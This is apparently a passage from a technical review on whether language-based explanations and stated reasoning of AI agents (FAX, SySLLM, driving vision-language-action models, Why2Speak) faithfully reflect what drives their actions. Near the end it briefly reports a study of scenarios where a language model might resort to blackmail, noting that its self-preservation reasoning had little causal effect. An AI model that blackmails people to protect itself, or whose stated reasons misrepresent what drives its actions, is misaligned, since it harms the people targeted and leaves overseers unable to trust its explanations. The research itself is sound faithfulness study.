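| FAX with reflection instead | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

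FAX did best on every kind of question, and its lead over the other language-model systems was largest on "why" questions. Fluency did not indicate faithfulness. For each of the three systems with almost perfect prose, at most 18% of predictions came true, a slightly lower share than for the barely readable dashboard.

The "reflection" row shows whether a second look at the draft would have been enough. Kim and colleagues had the language model reconsider the drafts from all 123 FAX runs without listing claims or calling tools. They scored these versions in a separate run, in which FAX got 0.40 rather than 0.46, so reflection's score of 0.18 should be compared with 0.40. The unrevised drafts also scored 0.18. FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and lost in four. Reconsidering the drafts therefore didn't improve their score, which makes sense because the language model had no new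 information about the agent.

The results lack a simple baseline, the score of an evaluator that always predicts the agent's original action, so it is hard to say how good 0.46 is. Random guessing among Crafter's 17 actions would score about 0.06, but this baseline might score much higher because many edits probably leave the action unchanged.

### Knowing the task instead of the model

Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on three standard datasets, where a classifier predicts whether a patient has diabetes, whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a borrower is a good credit risk. On these datasets, a prediction counts as correct if the edit moves the classifier's probability in the expected direction, so a random explanation should score about 0.5. The language model without tools averaged 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70, although it had no access to the classifier beyond the case it was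 explaining.

It could do this because it knows the subject, since high blood sugar suggests diabetes and any reasonable classifier will have learned that. To separate this knowledge from knowledge of the classifier, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (blood glucose, number of earlier crimes and loan size) and trained new classifiers on the rest.

| Explanations from | Classifier | Diabetes | Reoffending | Credit |
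|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | original | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Language model alone | retrained | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| FAX | original | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| FAX | retrained | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The language model's reported average fell to 0.60, while FAX stayed at 0.71. (The three scores printed for the language model average 0.63.) Most of the fall came from the reoffending data, and the language model did better on the diabetes data after the change. The experiment shows that familiarity with a task can be mistaken for knowledge of a model, but not that this always happens.

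### Tests that resemble the explanation

FAX checks its claims by editing states, and the benchmark scores them the same way. Kim and colleagues present this as a strength, since both steps rely on the agent's real behaviour, but it also lets the evaluator reuse FAX's results. Suppose the final explanation includes the finding that the agent still makes the pickaxe when the iron is gone. The evaluator can propose removing the iron, predict that the agent will make the pickaxe, and be right. The statement deserves some credit because it is true. But the test only repeats an experiment that FAX already ran, so it doesn't show that the explanation helps anyone predict the agent's behaviour in a new case.

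On the three datasets, Kim and colleagues guarded against this by giving predictions that copied an edit from the explanation only 0.3 of their usual weight. They describe no such rule for Crafter. With the rule, verification made little difference: FAX scored 0.70 on the original classifiers with verification and 0.71 without it. That comparison isn't conclusive, because predicting the direction of a probability is much easier than predicting one of 17 actions. But the Crafter results also fit the suspicion, because before verification the systems that could edit states did best on "what if" questions, which are almost requests for an edit.

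The reflection experiment can't answer the question, because it withheld both the verdicts and the new test results. A better control would delete the refuted claims from the draft without telling the language model what the tests found. Kim and colleagues have released the explanations and scores, so other researchers could also count how many of the evaluator's edits appear in the explanations.

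Another difficulty is that each explanation has its own five tests. Kim and colleagues reply that this follows earlier work on simulatability, which tests an explanation on the cases it applies to, and they concede that simple claims may lead to easier tests. Their score measures precision, or how often an explanation's predictions hold, but not how much of the agent's behaviour it covers. For the delivery robot, "It charges when the battery is low" is right in all four states with a low battery, so it could score a perfect 1. "It charges when the battery is low and otherwise delivers" covers all eight states and is wrong in one, when it rains and there is no parcel. If one of the five predictions concerned that state, the more informative explanation would get the lower score, 0.8.

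True statements can also lower precision if they are too general to identify an action. "Pacifist avoids attacking monsters" may be correct, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether the agent will walk left, walk right or place a stone. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an explanation.

They recommend reading the score together with a rating of informativeness, but this doesn't fill the gap. Raters are told to judge how confident a user would feel about predicting the agent, whether or not the explanation is correct. FAX got 0.90 on this rating both with and without verification. A fixed set of edited states, the same for every explanation of a given agent, would measure coverage directly.

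The results also depend on the evaluator. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with the smaller Qwen3-8B, FAX still came first, but its score fell to 0.28 and its lead over the next best system shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. Agreement between the two evaluators was moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). Both evaluators belong to the same family as the model that wrote the explanations, so the check can't rule out that models in this family are just good at interpreting each other's text. A human reader, or an evaluator from another developer, would provide a more independent test.

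Despite these doubts, testing claims on the agent is a real advance over asking a language model whether its explanation seems right. But FAX processed about 38,700 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) per question, 2.6 times as many as the version without verification.

### Summarising a whole policy in words

Other researchers use language models to describe what an agent generally does, rather than to explain one action. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SySLLM. It translates each observation and action into a sentence by fixed rules, collects the sentences from many episodes, and has GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. If the record is too long, the model summarises parts of it first and then combines the summaries. SySLLM produces several candidate summaries and keeps one whose meaning is a moderate distance from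 their average, to avoid both vagueness and excessive detail. It chooses by comparing the summaries with each other, without checking them against the agent.

For the longer 2025 version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues had graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half, and the students endorsed its points at the same rate. All of them rejected SySLLM's claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path and on adjacent squares.

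In a study with 192 other participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS video. But when participants had to pick out the described agent from three short clips, text readers did not do significantly better than video viewers on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one. Some participants also thought the text gave the agent's reasons. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners and that "The summary explains why." GPT-4 Turbo had only a record of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess.

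In MiniGrid, SySLLM correctly described the behaviour of an agent that acts at random as unstructured, which is evidence that it doesn't invent a sensible strategy for every agent. In Crafter, it described the random agent as trying to craft things without understanding what they required, and as failing to learn from its mistakes. The experts largely agreed with this summary, which describes the behaviour fairly but is wrong as an explanation. The agent picks its actions by chance, so understanding more would not change them.

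In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, a summary of her doctoral research, Admoni (2026) acknowledges that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent. Researchers have tried other ways to keep explanations faithful to the agent. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) uses a language model to interpret the user's question, but builds the answer from predicates that describe when the agent takes an action, and checks it against recorded data. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) instead train a language model to write the explanations, using rewards that imitate human judgements of explanations. They report that people and language models predicted agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those produced by other training methods.

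FAX's method could also be applied to policy summaries, at least where they make claims about causes. The students could not tell from a video whether the agent was checking for walls. To find out whether walls on adjacent squares affect what the agent does, a researcher could add one in many different states and count how often the agent's action changes.

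## Driving models and language models that state their own reasons

FAX and SySLLM use a second model to explain an agent that can't explain itself. Some newer agents instead write a reason before they act, such as "a truck blocks the lane, so change lanes". Nobody has to supply predicates or guess the agent's desires, because the agent produces its own abstraction of the state. The network also takes this text as input when it computes the action, so the text can influence the action but isn't guaranteed to.

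### From camera to path

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into text and movements. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained one to drive. From an observation o, such as the camera view, it produces four things in order:

1. z₁, a description of the scene
2. z₂, a justification for what the car will do
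3. z₃, a manoeuvre, made up of a speed decision ("yield") and a steering decision ("lane keeping")
4. a, a path of 24 points for the next six seconds

Reasoning can be functional, meaning that it improves the driving, without being faithful. In a faithful model, as Foutter and colleagues define it, each step depends only on the one before:

p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

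A driving model is called mechanistically faithful if interventions on the text it generates confirm that the text determines its action. For example, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" has to produce a right turn, even if the camera image implied staying in the lane.

No competent driver could satisfy the formula literally. Its last factor makes the path depend only on the manoeuvre, so the car would make the same right turn whether the corner was 5 or 40 metres away. The paper's own model computes the path from both the image and the text. A more workable requirement would be for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the image to determine where the car makes it.

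Behavioural faithfulness is easier to check because doing so requires only recorded outputs. Foutter and colleagues check whether five pairs are consistent: image and scene description, scene description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. They acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks while computing its path without using the text. They also argue that every mechanistically faithful model would pass, but this assumes that the network uses words in their ordinary sense. If writing "turn right" made a car turn left, the text would control the path but describe it incorrectly.

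### Rewarding consistent reasons

Foutter and colleagues first tested Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was no better. The researchers therefore added a reward for consistency, which comes from a smaller model called Pinocchio. Pinocchio estimates how likely each of the five pairs is to fit, and was trained on 40,000 records labelled by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

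Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of judgements, depending on the pair. But for the second pair, it was instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so the labels don't test whether the justification follows from the description.

The driving model was trained on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany. "Error" is the average distance between the predicted path and the one actually driven.

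| Reward in the final training stage | Error | All five pairs fit |
|---|---|---|
| No final stage | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Match with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Own text favours own path (ADE-Swap) | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, with a small loss of accuracy. Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and also judged the results, so part of its lead in consistency may come from learning Gemini's standards.

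ADE-Swap rewards the model if its path is more probable given its own text than given text for a different manoeuvre. This is closer to an overwriting test than the other rewards are, but the model trained with it was hardly more consistent than the one rewarded only for an accurate path (43.9% against 43.4%). Foutter and colleagues measured only whether the text and path were consistent, not whether changing the text would change the path, so this result doesn't show that ADE-Swap failed.

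The paper also tests the models on 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted hazards, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio gave a reason and a path that both suited the hazard and matched each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three. The Pinocchio model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path changed without an adequate stated reason. Some of these changes may have been reactions to the artificial imagery, which none of the models had seen in training.

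### Overwriting the reasons of four driving models

Foutter and colleagues used the change from "lane keeping" to "turn right" only to illustrate their definition. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind on four existing models. They edited a model's own reasoning, fed it back with the same images, and measured how far the path moved. Since any rewording might move the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

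effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

The table gives average effects in metres. ORION's results come from 799 scenes in a dataset built on *nuScenes*, and the others from 349 recorded driving events. The last column shows how far the path moved when the model received blank camera images.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Different decision | Cameras blanked |
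|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Deleting the reasoning text changes the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it does. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision has the larger effect, though still only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its reasoning moves the path hardly more than a paraphrase does, so the other inputs seem to be enough for its usual path. The averages don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text prescribed, or whether many paths shifted slightly and a few changed completely.

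In a separate test on unedited outputs, Manalu and colleagues checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on the *nuScenes*-based data. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance, even though its path depends more on the content of its text than AutoVLA's does.

Both figures have other possible explanations. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) supports this kind of explanation. It trained driving models with different inputs and found that removing the navigation and motion data lowered planning scores sharply, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. Alpamayo's reasoning includes small movements such as "nudge right", and on a road that bends left, a car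 can nudge right within its lane and still end up to the left of where it started.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images the object a model had cited as relevant. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always match that reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on causal questions, such as what would change if a traffic light turned red. It found no statistical correlation across the models between accuracy on these questions and accuracy of the predicted paths, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

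### A robot arm that follows its text

Written reasoning has more influence when the image doesn't show what the goal is. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm on ten tasks set in the same scene, so only language determined which one to do. They replaced object names, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box".

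When the arm received a wrong instruction and reasoned from it, its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points. The researchers then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the arm's reasoning with what it generates from the correct instruction. Success rose by 47.8 points, to 38.0 points below normal. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning contained the wrong object, success was 20.8 points below normal. The arm evidently uses its reasoning, but it also responds directly to the instruction, apparently more strongly.

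### Speaking for the right reason

It is hard to tell whether a driving model has stated the correct reason, because recorded paths don't include reasons. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) uses a task where the correct reason is known. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The conversations are synthetic, and each opportunity to speak belongs to one of five types: correcting a fact, defining a concept, providing data, identifying a source, or synthesising what others have written.

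The language model Qwen3-8B can decide directly or write its reasoning first. When it decided directly, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments that called for silence and missed 2.6% of the opportunities to speak. Reasoning first lowered the first figure to 23.2% but raised the second to 57.9%. Training the model to decide directly gave better decisions than reasoning did (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.54, averaged over speaking and silence), but the trained model gave no reasons to inspect.

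Mendi and Bent then trained the reasoning version by reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first was for correct decisions. The second added a 30% bonus if a correct decision differed from the one the model made when its reasoning was cut short. Neither reward reliably improved the decisions, but the stated reasons matched the correct type more often.

| Training | Stated reason is correct | Effect of the reasoning's content |
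|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.126 |
| Correct decisions | 0.425 | 0.046 |
| Correct decisions, with bonus | 0.474 | 0.080 |

The last column measures how much the content of the reasoning affects the decision. Before training, cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the change therefore comes from disrupting the usual format, and only the difference of 12.6 percentage points shows the effect of the half that remained.

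The stated reasons became more accurate, but their content didn't have more effect on the decisions. Mendi and Bent ran each kind of training three times, and in all six runs the effect of the content was smaller than before training. The results varied more between runs than between rewards, so they don't establish that training reduces the effect. The bonus probably failed because a model can earn it by depending on the presence of text, regardless of its content.

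The accuracy figures are also uncertain. GPT-5, another language model, sorted the stated reasons into the five types. Two people who did the same for 120 of them agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reported counts imply around 150 examples per version, so the difference between 0.425 and 0.474 is about seven examples.

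The score measures whether the stated type fits the conversation, so even a perfect score would not show that the model had stated its own reason. Suppose an assistant speaks whenever the latest message contains a date. When a group agrees on the wrong deadline, the assistant writes that it is correcting a fact. That type is correct, but the assistant spoke because of the date. Training could make it better at recognising the type without changing the rule that makes it speak. It would get no credit for writing "because the message contains a date", even though that is its true reason.

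### Looking for the reason before the text

Mendi and Bent also trained linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers used to find plans in the Sokoban networks. Before the model began to write, a probe identified the correct type with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.34.

The most informative cases are those in which the untrained model stated a wrong type. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's answer matched the stated type in 40% of these cases and the correct type in 20%. Before the reasoning, the figures were 26% and 35%, a difference that chance could explain. By the end of the reasoning, the network's activity contains the text it has just written, so the probe may only be detecting that text. The later result therefore doesn't establish that the stated reason was the model's own.

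Another probe predicted the decision to speak or stay silent. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "speak" case above a "silent" one, so 0.5 is chance. Before the reasoning it scored 0.66, little better than a classifier that used only the words of the conversation (0.63). The score stayed near that level for the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. In the version trained to decide directly, the score was above 0.99 from the start.

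Mendi and Bent take this as a sign that the reasoning model decides while it writes. The late jump is weak evidence for that, because the last sentences of the reasoning probably state the decision. The low early scores are better evidence that the model does not decide in advance, though a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The early signal was also somewhat stronger when the model read full conversations instead of short excerpts.

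### Interpreting an overwriting test

Changing the text a driving model produces can establish more than a probe can, but what it establishes depends on which outcomes are compared. Suppose a car approaches a junction where it could go straight or turn right. Its model outputs "lane keeping", and a tester changes this to "turn right".

| Result | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
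| The car turns right, but a paraphrase of the original text has no effect | The content of the text can determine the manoeuvre | Whether the car would have kept its lane without the original text |
| The car keeps its lane | The other inputs outweigh the text here | Whether the text matters in less clear situations |
| The path changes, but filler changes it just as much | The network depends on having text in the usual format | Whether the content has a smaller effect |
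| The path changes, but not to the right | The text influences the path | Whether the text describes the path correctly |
| The car turns right after the edit, but not when it writes "turn right" itself | The network reacts to something unusual in the edit | What normally determines the manoeuvre |

The junction matters because a car beside a wall should ignore "turn right". A model that obeyed its text everywhere would be more faithful by the strict definition, but also more dangerous.

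The test in the last row may mislead because the rest of the reasoning still supports keeping the lane. The model may never have seen such a contradiction in training, and it might follow the most recent words only because the text no longer makes sense. The robot arm's results are open to a similar doubt, because "Turn on the cream cheese box" is such an odd instruction that the arm may have relied on the inserted reasoning more than it normally would.

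Unusual edits can also make the text seem less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that artificial edits to a language model's reasoning had smaller and less stable effects on its decisions than resampling, in which the model writes the text again and the researchers select a version with the property they want. They also found that, in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether it did.

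A tester could have the driving model write its reasoning many times for the same images and instructions, then compare the paths that follow "turn right" with those that follow "lane keeping". Because the inputs are identical, a consistent difference between the two groups would come from the text. The test would not show that the manoeuvre label alone caused the difference, since the justifications would differ too. It also would not work if the model never wrote "turn right" in that scene.
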